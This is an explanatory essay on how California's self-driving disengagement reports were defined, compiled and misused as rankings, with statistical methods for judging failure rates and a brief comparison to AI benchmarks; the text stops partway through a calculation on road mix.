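# Misleading progress metrics in self-driving cars and what they teach about tracking AI capabilities

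## What disengagement rates are and why they became the public measure of progress

A disengagement rate measures how often the automation in a self-driving test car stops driving and a human takes over. From 2014 California required every company testing such cars on its public roads to report these events, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the figures each year. Outsiders began using them to judge how close the technology was to working and which company was ahead, although the DMV said repeatedly that they were not meant for comparing companies. In April 2026 California dropped the measure in favour of other safety reports.

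A disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the miles driven. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, had 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles of automated driving in California in the year to November 2017, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. That is 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles, or 5,596 miles per disengagement. News stories used both forms, so a low number was good in some stories and a high number was good in others.

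### Cars with and without a human in charge

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras, radar and usually lasers, and its software steers and brakes. In most testing, a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches both the road and the automation, and takes over when the system signals a fault or the car seems about to do something unsafe. The safety driver then drives by hand until it makes sense to switch the automation back on. Only automated miles count toward the disengagement rate, and they can be a minority of the miles driven. The developer Aurora drove 39,729 test miles on public roads in 2019, with the software in control for 13,429 of them.

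In driverless operation, nobody in the car has the job of taking over, though staff elsewhere may give remote assistance by advising the car or controlling it directly. A regular driverless service open to the public is a deployment, for which California issues a separate permit. The California DMV introduced its deployment rules in April 2018. An applicant must specify the car's operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it can drive. In early 2019, 62 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, and only one held a permit to test without one (California DMV, 2019).

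Driver assistance can look like self-driving to a passenger, but the human is still the driver. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and keep its speed while a person constantly supervises. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving whenever it is on. California's reporting requirement started at Level 3. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package counts as Level 2, so the company could hold a testing permit and still have almost nothing to report. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, found that Tesla was among 34 permit holders that declared no testing for 2020.

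### What California asked for

The testing programme opened in September 2014, under a state law of 2012. Permit holders had to report every collision and, once a year, their disengagements. A disengagement had to be reported if the car or its driver detected a failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the driver to take control at once. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* quoted the DMV as saying that it chose this wording to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement." Companies therefore had to decide for themselves which takeovers were routine, and they used different standards.

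California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021) was a short form on which a company filled in one row per disengagement, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road, the facts that caused the disengagement, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended automated mode. In a separate section, the company entered each car's automated miles by month. It did not have to say where or in what weather it had driven the thousands of miles between disengagements.

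Each report covered December 1 to November 30 and was due by January 1. A company's first report could cover almost two years, because it began on the day the company got its permit and ended in November of the following year. Companies left out simulation, private test tracks, everything they did in other states, and driving under a deployment permit.

### How a compliance form became a league table

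Other figures were available. For example, Waymo's *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018) reported 2.7 billion simulated miles in a year and more than 20,000 scenarios on the company's private track. But no rival had to publish equivalent figures, so nobody could compare them. The California filings covered every permit holder that tested in the state, over the same twelve months and on the same form. A February 2020 story in Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona and Florida required no disclosure, which was partly why they had become testing hubs.

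The filings also arrived every winter and produced one number per company, so reporters could follow trends and rank the companies. *The Numbers Don't Lie* (Davies, 2017) announced "report card time" for the industry and said that everyone was passing. A year later, Claims Journal (2018) compared Waymo's 0.18 disengagements per thousand miles with 0.8 for General Motors, which owned the San Francisco developer Cruise. The Robot Report judged Waymo's cars "hands down the most reliable" on the state's roads. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) listed 28 companies, from Waymo at 11,017 miles per disengagement down to Uber at 0.4. Apple came second to last, and Crowe called its performance amateurish.

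Some reporters were more cautious. In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Harris reviewed the filings for 2016, when the car-parts maker Bosch had 1,467 disengagements per thousand miles and Waymo had 0.2. Harris warned that this did not make Waymo's cars 8,000 times safer, because each company counted disengagements in its own way. The programmes also differed greatly in size. Bosch had driven 983 miles in three vehicles, while Waymo's 60 cars had driven more than 95 percent of all the automated miles in the state.

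The companies publicised their disengagement rates when the rates were good. The clearest case is Waymo in February 2019. On the day the DMV released the 2018 reports, Waymo published a post about its own result, topped by a chart of its falling rate. The rate had dropped from 0.18 to 0.09 disengagements per thousand miles, which the post described as both a 50 percent reduction and a 96 percent increase in the distance between disengagements. Waymo wrote that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job." But the DMV said in its own announcement that the reports did not support broad conclusions about what the technology could do.

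Waymo said in the same post that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling varied situations. It qualified this by adding that disengagements would also occur as the company entered new territory, and that these were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems to fix. Both statements are reasonable, but together they would have let Waymo present either a fall or a rise in the rate as progress, and a reader who had only the rate could not have disputed it.

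A year later Waymo's rate had improved again, to one disengagement every 13,219 miles, but the company now said on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish it from competitors. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully signalled readiness for commercial service. But in February 2021 Cruise advertised on its blog a rate of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020, and none in the final three months, which it called a tenfold improvement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in automated vehicles, thought some of the industry's objections were valid and others disingenuous, because companies could have explained each disengagement far more fully.

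Investors and their advisers also followed the figures. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* remarked that Cruise's improvement in 2017 would surely please GM's shareholders. The market research firm IDTechEx charted the filings in its work on robotaxi developers, and Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* presented one such study as a view of the competition for dominance in the industry. It is harder to tell how much the rates affected investment. The 2020 Claims Journal story mentioned that some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion, but it did not say they based that valuation on disengagements.

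### The figures for Waymo and Cruise

The two companies at the top of most rankings reported the following. Each year ends on November 30.

| Year | Waymo: miles | Waymo: disengagements | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles | Cruise: disengagements | Cruise: miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 131,676 | 105 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 1,271,587 | 114 | 11,017 | 447,621 | about 86 | 5,205 |
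| 2019 | about 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | over 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 | about 876,000 | about 21 | about 41,700 |
| 2022 | – | – | about 17,000 | 863,111 | 9 | 95,901 |

These numbers come from company statements and press accounts of the filings, not from the filings themselves. *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports* (Tan, 2022) notes that the DMV archives reports after two years and sends them out on request. Most readers therefore see the figures second-hand. The 2017 Cruise entries come from a magazine article that Consumer Watchdog reproduced; The Robot Report gave a slightly lower mileage. Crowe's two articles supply most of the 2018 figures and all of the 2020 figures, and Techwire's *Autopilot Vehicle Safety Improving but Hiccups Remain* gives Waymo's count of 114. The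 2019 figures come from Claims Journal and a copy of a Verge article at The Verge Today. Waymo's 292 comes from another Verge article, copied at TechYes. *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, from the chip designer EnSilica, reports Cruise's nine disengagements in 2022. Waymo's rate for that year comes from a post on Tesla Motors Club, an internet forum, and is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Counts marked "about" are the mileage divided by the published rate.

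Small discrepancies remain. Dividing Waymo's 2018 mileage by its 114 disengagements gives 11,154 miles per disengagement, about one percent more than the company published. The table's middle rows roughly match an outside estimate. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), a statistical study that used the DMV's data directly, put both companies at around 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles for the two years to November 2019, and the table gives 0.08 for Waymo and 0.12 for Cruise.

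Other published tables differ from this one by much more. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites the DMV's reports but lists 63 disengagements for Waymo in 2021, where the press counted 292. Waymo's count for 2017 was also 63. Waymo's distance between disengagements grew by 23 percent in 2021 if the count was 63, but fell by almost three quarters if it was 292.

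The DMV's statewide totals contradict the mileage figures from Chen and colleagues, who give Waymo, Cruise and a third developer, Pony.ai, a combined 6.1 million miles for 2022. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* gives 9,068,861 miles for all companies in 2023, about 3.3 million more than the year before, so the 2022 total for the whole state was less than 5.8 million. Chen and colleagues also list 54 disengagements for Cruise in 2023, but Cruise reported none for that year, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Their finding that the leading systems improved steadily, by 19 to 25 percent a year, should therefore carry no weight.

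Disengagement and crash reports are easy to miscopy. The originals were PDF files and scans, some handwritten, so Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) spent more than three months turning them into spreadsheets for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*. Two of the researchers extracted the data independently, and their entries disagreed in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

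Judged only by the disengagement rates in the table, Cruise overtook Waymo in 2021 and was more than five times as good by 2022, yet California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.

The amount of testing behind such figures grew greatly but unevenly. Companies drove a combined 500,000 or so automated test miles in the 2017 reporting year and about 2 million in the next. The total fell by half from 9 million in 2023 to 4,498,066 in the year covered by California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It then recovered to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, the latest year published, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). These totals exclude deployment miles, so a company's recorded mileage falls when it moves cars from testing into regular service.

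### A similar yardstick in AI

Progress in artificial intelligence also has a public measure, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. Developers publish their systems' scores when they release them, and anyone can rank the systems by score. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people treated California's disengagement reports, which existed to monitor testing, as a benchmark for ranking companies. According to the paper, a comparison holds only if the event counted reflects the ability in question and the systems had similar opportunities to fail under similar conditions. Benchmarks have an advantage because they are designed for comparison and every system faces the same tasks, but their scores can still mislead. The paper cites studies in which conclusions changed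 when researchers collected new test questions, and others on test material leaking before the test.

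## Establishing what each company counted as a failure

To compare two failure rates, a reader has to know which events each rate counts. The companies testing in California used such different criteria that the same afternoon of driving could have counted as a dozen disengagements at one company and none at another.

### The wording of the rule

The old definition of a disengagement appeared in the California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It covered detected failures of the technology, and it covered takeovers by the test driver only when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to "take immediate manual control."

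The regulation did not say whether "requires" should be judged by what the driver could see or by what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist without slowing and the safety driver brakes. The software might have braked half a second later, in which case the takeover prevented nothing. But the driver could not have known that, and waiting to find out would have been reckless. The takeover counts under the first test, but not under the second if the software would have braked in time.

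Failures of the technology were also hard to define. Templeton (2022) pointed out in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that good software constantly tests itself and issues warnings, most of them minor, and that each team decides which warnings are serious enough for the software to disengage. A team that makes its checks stricter will therefore report more failures even if its car drives as well as before. Companies also differed on whether to count disengagements at the start and finish of a drive. Jalopnik reported that Nissan did not count them, while the chipmaker Nvidia did.

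In an April 2017 letter, Apple asked the DMV to narrow the definition to an unexpected event or failure that forced the driver to act "in order to prevent a crash or traffic violation," according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017). Apple wanted to exclude harmless software faults, takeovers at the driver's discretion, and takeovers at the system's known limits, such as at construction zones. The DMV had also proposed that companies describe the incident each takeover had prevented. Apple objected in the letter, which autoevolution reproduced, that this called for speculation.

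The California DMV replied to these requests in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018). It refused to exempt construction zones, because the reports were supposed to reveal situations that the technology could not handle safely. It agreed that companies need not report a planned return to manual driving, such as at the end of a test. It gave no specific answer about takeovers at the driver's discretion, which were the hardest to classify. It also dropped two proposed fields, one for the incident that a disengagement had prevented and one for whether the disengagement was safety-related or a planned test. As a result, the standard form had no field that distinguished a near-crash from a precaution.

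When a commenter complained that the meaning of "disengagement" was unclear, the California DMV answered in 2018 that the regulation "clearly defines" it. But its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 regulations, which replaced disengagements with a narrower kind of failure, says the old rule "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." That is hard to reconcile with the old rule's text, which required reporting only under certain conditions, or with the DMV's earlier explanation that it had worded the rule to exclude routine events. If the 2026 description is right, companies that reported only necessary takeovers broke the rule for years. The text supports those companies' reading better, but a reader cannot tell from the rule alone what any company counted.

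### From a takeover to a reported disengagement

Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so many takeovers happen when nothing would have gone wrong. The more sophisticated developers review the takeovers afterwards, and how they classify them determines how many they report to the DMV.

The procedure begins when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button and the automation switches off. The car keeps a record of what its sensors detected and what its software was planning. Engineers load this record into a simulator and let the software drive on as if the driver had not intervened. They check whether the simulated car hits something, breaks a traffic rule or blocks the road. The company reports only the driver takeovers that it judges necessary for safety. Templeton wrote that when the software itself hands back control, the company must report the event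 even if later testing suggests that the car could have continued.

Google's first report to the DMV, for September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much a failure count depends on which events are included. Google wrote that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 automated miles. The system had detected a failure in 272 of them, and the driver had taken over to keep the car operating safely in the other 69. When Google replayed those 69 takeovers in simulation, the car made contact with another object in 13. Google judged that its car would have been at fault in 10 of the 13.

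| Events counted | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Takeovers for safe operation | 69 | 6,150 |
| Simulated contacts | 13 | 32,641 |
| Simulated contacts with Google's car at fault | 10 | 42,433 |

All four rates describe the same cars on the same roads, but the highest is 34 times the lowest. Which one is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer looking for faulty sensors would want the 272 detected failures, while someone asking how often the car would have hit something without a safety driver would want the 13 contacts.

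A simulated contact is also an estimate, because it depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In reality, an oncoming driver might have swerved or a pedestrian might have stepped back. The company that builds the simulator also decides how to interpret the results. Two honest companies could therefore replay identical takeovers and report different numbers. Templeton thought that even if companies agreed on a scale, it would be hard without audits to make sure they all measured the same way.

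Many companies may not have filtered their disengagements at all. Templeton guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to isolate true safety events, and that those reporting fewer might not be. Toyota is a likely example of the second group. It had a disengagement every 0.62 miles in 2019, according to Crowe, and the law firm Fenwick (2020) noted that Toyota's research institute described almost all of its events as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement." Waymo had one every 13,219 miles that year. Waymo was almost certainly ahead, but the ratio of 21,000 to one compares a company that replayed its takeovers with one that seems to have reported its drivers' precautions.

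### Cruise's "reportable disengagements"

The 28,520 miles that Cruise advertised for 2020 were miles per "reportable disengagement." An earlier filing used the term "qualifying" disengagements, which Cruise declined to explain. In practice, both terms covered the events that Cruise judged to meet the legal definition. The company announced that it had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of 2020, but its safety drivers could still have taken over many times during that time.

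In November 2017, a traffic light in San Francisco turned red while a Cruise car was on a crosswalk, and the safety driver took over and drove through the junction to avoid blocking the crosswalk. Jalopnik did not find the event among the four disengagements in Cruise's filing for that month. Cruise replied that it had to report only system failures and takeovers for immediate safety, and that this was neither. The regulation does contain the word "immediate," so the reading is defensible, but it left out an event that showed the car was not ready to work without a human.

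The number of unreported takeovers may have been large. Cruise reported six qualifying disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016, or about one every 380 miles. Jalopnik cited an account in The Information, a technology news site, in which a person involved in the testing at that time said a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements within several dozen miles, or roughly one every ten miles. If so, Cruise reported about one in forty of them. This estimate relies on one anonymous source and a vague distance, but even if it is far off, Cruise left most safety-related takeovers out of the filing.

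### Apple's change of rule in 2018

Apple changed its counting rule partway through its first report, which covered April 2017 to November 2018. Until June 2018 it reported every disengagement. In 24,604 automated miles, its drivers took over 40,198 times and its software gave up control 36,359 times. Drivers were told to take over for construction zones, approaching emergency vehicles and anything else beyond the system's proven abilities. From July Apple reported only "Important Disengagements," those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It counted 28 in 56,135 miles. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019) took these figures from Apple's covering letter, in which the company called its earlier practice "over-inclusive."

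Apple's cars averaged about a third of a mile between disengagements under the earlier rule and 2,005 miles under the later one, more than 6,000 times as far. The cars may have improved during 2018, but an increase that large must come almost entirely from the change in definition. The new rule closely resembled the one Apple proposed in 2017, which the DMV did not adopt.

News stories still gave Apple a single figure of 1.1 miles per disengagement, which helped put it near the bottom of the rankings. Nearly all the disengagements in that figure came from the months before July, while 70 percent of the miles came from the months after, so it doesn't describe Apple's cars under either rule. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) explained the change but still presented 1.1 miles as the result "if the full data is counted." Apple had stopped reporting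 most events, so nobody outside the company had the full data.

MacDailyNews (2019) gave 69,510 disengagements for Apple. Crowe's figures of 871.65 disengagements per thousand miles over 79,745 miles give the same total, so any version near 7,000 is missing a digit. The counts in Apple's letter add up to 76,585 because they begin in April 2017. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) noted that the published rate starts in December of that year.

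MacDailyNews also repeated a preliminary total of 73,550 disengagements for all companies, which would put Apple's share at 95 percent. But the rate and mileage in Crowe's list imply about 70,000 disengagements for Uber alone, so that total cannot have included Uber's full count. With Uber included, Apple's share was about half.

Apple's later figures are just as hard to interpret. It reported one disengagement every 118 miles for 2019 and one every 145 miles for 2020. Fortune (2021) took the rise as a sign that the technology had improved, and gave the 2018 figure as about one mile. The 2019 figure looks about a hundred times better than that, but seventeen times worse than the 2,005 miles of late 2018. Apple may have broadened its rule again or moved to harder roads, and the rates do not show which.

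### Trivial and grave events in one count

Even a company that never changes its rule adds together events of very different importance. Two of Apple's 28 Important Disengagements were minor collisions in which other motorists hit its cars, while the rest involved no collision at all. A study from Munich shows what a single count can contain. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a Volkswagen van with open-source self-driving software along a suburban route in September 2025. They completed 26 rides and 236 automated kilometres, with 30 disengagements. An expert then reviewed the recordings and put each disengagement on one of five levels:

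- **Critical safety failure:** without the takeover, an accident was highly probable.
- **Precautionary:** the car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory violation:** the car was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger.
- **Operational deadlock:** the car had stopped safely and could not continue.
- **False positive:** the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver took over anyway.

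Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. In five, the car was approaching an object it had detected, and the driver apparently did not trust it to respond. Three more takeovers stopped the car from running a red light. In another eight, the car was stuck, usually behind vehicles parked in its lane. The remaining 13 included the most dangerous events. Twice, the connection between the software and the vehicle failed during a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In another case, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and accelerated towards it.

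The full count gives one disengagement every 7.9 kilometres. Excluding the false positives raises the distance to 9.8 kilometres, and also excluding the deadlocks and the red lights would raise it to 18.2 kilometres. A company that read California's rule as Cruise did could have argued for omitting most of the deadlocks, since a stationary car may pose no immediate danger. But when a driverless taxi deadlocks, it strands its passenger and blocks a lane.

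The grading also has weaknesses. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the levels depend on the annotator's judgment, and they worked only from recordings, without asking the drivers what they had seen. They suggest adding physical measures such as the time left before a collision. Such measures would help with near-crashes but not with deadlocks or needless takeovers, because no collision is approaching in those cases.

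Precautionary takeovers are probably common in the California data too. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that human drivers initiated an average of 86 percent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, some of them purely out of caution. A company's count therefore depends partly on how cautious its drivers are, and could change with new drivers even if the software stayed the same.

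### What researchers can learn from the descriptions

The reports are more useful for their individual entries than for their totals. When companies complained in 2017 that the reports misled the public, the DMV answered that it used them to learn where the technology failed and to check whether developers were fixing the causes. The entries can serve those purposes even if the companies' totals are not comparable.

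Khan and colleagues used the descriptions to catalogue 38 kinds of failure. Among the reports with a known cause, about 24 percent involved wrong predictions of what other road users would do, 21 percent the car's planning of its own movements, and 17 percent its perception. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 6,584 reports for 2023 by similar descriptions. Prediction errors that led to a poor driving plan accounted for 1,926 of them. An engineer could reasonably conclude from both studies that predicting other people's behaviour deserved attention. Reliability researchers can also use the dates and mileage to test whether a company's failures are becoming rarer, provided that its counting rule has stayed the same.

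Descriptions also let researchers discard uninformative entries. According to Khan and colleagues, a study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and removed about 147,000 from two companies because all the driver-initiated ones had the same description, "operator takeover." The two companies were probably Apple and Uber, whose counts add up to almost exactly that number. Their habits accounted for nearly all of the statewide rate of 4.35 disengagements per hundred miles, which a reader could not have known from the rate alone.

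The descriptions were often poor, however. The regulation required enough plain-language detail for a non-technical person to understand what had happened, but Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 reports, because each company reused its own templates. Fenwick noted that the common phrase "perception discrepancy" could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction, though the developer Pony.ai described each event specifically. According to Ward's review of earlier research, a team that tried to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios found that many lacked the detail to reconstruct the event. The percentages for each cause also give more weight to companies that report more events, so they do not show how often a typical self-driving car makes each kind of mistake.

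### Questions to ask of any count

- **Which events were eligible?** Look for exclusions such as planned tests, the end of a drive, or a car that is stuck but in no danger.
- **Who decided whether an event qualified?** If the company did, find out whether anyone outside it could check the decision.
- **Did the decision rest on what happened or on what would have happened?** A count based on simulation inherits the simulator's assumptions.
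- **How many events did the company leave out?** Cruise's 27 disengagements for 2020 would mean one thing if it had discarded 50 takeovers and another if it had discarded 5,000.
- **Did the rule stay the same for the whole period?** If it changed, calculate a separate rate for each part.
- **How serious were the events?** If the source does not grade them, a falling count may mean fewer near-crashes or only calmer drivers.

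## Calculating a failure rate and allowing for chance and driving conditions

Chance and driving conditions can distort a failure rate even when the reader knows which events the company counted. A car that gets no better or worse will still fail more often in some years than in others by chance, and more often on a crowded street than on an empty highway. The California filings contain enough information to work out the effect of chance, but much less about driving conditions.

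### Putting a range around a count

Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles for 2022, or one every 95,901 miles. Suppose its cars had the same small chance of a disengagement in every mile, and that one disengagement made the next neither more nor less likely. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of disengagements that such cars would have over that distance, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

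e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Cruise saw nine disengagements, but the expected number, μ, could easily have been higher or lower. A fleet with a μ of 6 would have nine or more disengagements in about 15 percent of years, and a fleet with a μ of 13 would have nine or fewer in about 17 percent.

To get a range, statisticians discard the values of μ that would make the observed count very surprising. At μ = 17.1, the chance of nine or fewer is 2.5 percent, and at μ = 4.1, the chance of nine or more is 2.5 percent. Dividing Cruise's mileage by those two limits gives a range of 50,500 to 210,000 miles per disengagement. This range is called a 95 percent confidence interval because ranges calculated this way contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time. In a spreadsheet, the limits for a count k are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k)/2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k+2)/2.

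The relative width of the range depends on the number of events, and miles matter only because they produce events. Here is the same calculation for several filings:

| Filing | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoX, 2021 | 1 | 50,100 | 50,100 | 9,000 to 2 million |
| Cruise, 2021 | about 21 | about 876,000 | about 41,700 | 27,000 to 67,000 |
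| DiDi, 2021 | 1 | about 40,700 | about 40,700 | 7,300 to 1.6 million |
| Waymo, 2020 | 21 | 628,839 | 29,945 | 20,000 to 48,000 |
| Waymo, 2021 | 292 | over 2.3 million | about 7,900 | 7,000 to 8,900 |
| Cruise, 2022 | 9 | 863,111 | 95,901 | 50,500 to 210,000 |

AutoX, a Chinese developer, came first in the 2021 rankings with only one disengagement. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that James Jeffs, an analyst at IDTechEx, advised taking this "with a pinch of salt" because a second disengagement would have halved AutoX's miles per disengagement. The interval is so wide that AutoX's cars could have been several times worse than Cruise's or many times better, so we can't tell from the ranking which company's cars were better.

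Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between Cruise and Waymo in 2022. EnSilica gives Waymo's rate as one disengagement every 17,060 miles. At that rate, Cruise would be expected to have about 51 disengagements over the miles it drove, and the chance of nine or fewer would be below one in a trillion. Waymo's rate is also uncertain, but if Waymo drove about as far as it had in 2021, the interval runs from roughly 14,000 to 20,000 miles per disengagement, far below the bottom of Cruise's interval.

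So chance does not explain the gap, but the interval can't show whether the cause was a better car, easier roads or stricter criteria for what to report. According to EnSilica, eight of Cruise's nine disengagements were takeovers to prevent an accident that another driver would have caused, and the ninth was a precaution about lane keeping. Counting only the faults in Cruise's own driving would leave one event and an interval from 155,000 to 34 million miles per disengagement.

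Assuming a constant rate is also a simplification. Companies change their software during the year, so *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* let the rate vary over time and checked whether cars in the same fleet differed. Failures can also come in clusters. If a mapping error causes the same takeover at the same junction five times in a week, those five events carry little more information than one, and the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

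### When the count is zero

A reader can still put an upper limit on the failure rate when the count is zero. With k at zero, the Poisson formula reduces to e^(−μ), the probability of driving the whole distance without a failure. That probability falls to 5 percent when μ reaches 2.996, or about 3. After n miles without a failure, a reader can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n failures per mile, a result known as the "rule of three."

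The Robot Report reported that Cruise claimed a "10x improvement" for having no disengagements at the end of 2020, a claim the rule of three can test. If a quarter of that year's 770,049 miles fell in the last three months, Cruise drove about 192,500 miles without a disengagement, and the rule puts the true figure at 64,000 miles per disengagement or better. That beats the year's average of 28,520, so Cruise had good grounds for reporting some improvement in its count. But a run of that length is too short to demonstrate a tenfold improvement. Even from the 2019 rate of 12,221 miles per disengagement, that would mean reaching about 122,000, which would take about 367,000 miles without a disengagement to demonstrate.

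Cruise also picked the three months after seeing the results. Any long record contains periods with few failures, so a company that can choose which period to report can usually find a favorable one. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper on crash statistics by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, recommends justifying the choice of time period in reports.

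A record of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when human drivers would have had more crashes over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded no crash with a serious injury or death in its driverless service in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its safety page showed a 100 percent reduction for each city. In Los Angeles, the cars had driven 67.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten such crashes. A service no safer than human drivers would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of recording zero there. In Austin, human drivers would have had 3.6 such crashes over the 21.1 million miles driven, and the chance of recording zero would be about 3 percent. In Atlanta, they would have had 1.9 over 8.6 million miles, and the chance would be about 15 percent.

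### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

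Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million automated miles by then and had killed nobody. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

The 275 million is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, about measuring the rate precisely and about showing that the cars are better than people:

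| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision in the middle row requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also allows for bad luck. With 5 billion miles, a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would still fail the test half the time, and 11 billion miles cuts that to one time in five. A fleet that was only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles.

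Driverless Future, a website on automated driving, argued that RAND's calculation should count fatal crashes, not deaths. This is reasonable because the formula assumes independent events and several people can die in one crash, but the change only raises the figure from 275 million to 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters for small counts such as Cruise's nine disengagements, where the usual normal approximation gives limits of about 3 and 15 instead of 4.1 and 17.1. It matters little for RAND's larger figures, which involve 43 deaths or more, and it does not apply to the 275 million, which RAND calculated without the normal distribution.

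The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and, according to Scanlon and colleagues, 1.20 in 2024. Using the 2024 rate lowers the required distance to 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known and acknowledged that this made their totals too small.

Testing fleets in 2016 could not realistically cover such distances, but a large commercial service can. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the public was already on board for these miles, so they could not have informed the decision to start the service. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and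 would also need simulation, staged scenarios and pilot projects.

The same limit applies to any claim about a rare failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that something fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts without a failure. After 100 such attempts, the failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The attempts also have to resemble real use. Strictly, they are evidence only about the version tested, so a developer who releases new software every month has to justify counting miles driven on earlier versions.

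This is also why disengagements were an attractive measure. Most fleets had enough of them in a year to calculate a usable rate, which they could not do for deaths. But nobody knew how many disengagements corresponded to one death.

### How a change of roads moves the rate

Suppose a car manages 20,000 miles per disengagement on highways and 1,000 in cities. If 20 percent of its miles are in cities, its combined rate is:

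0.2/1,000 + 0.8/20,000 = 0.00024 disengagements per mile

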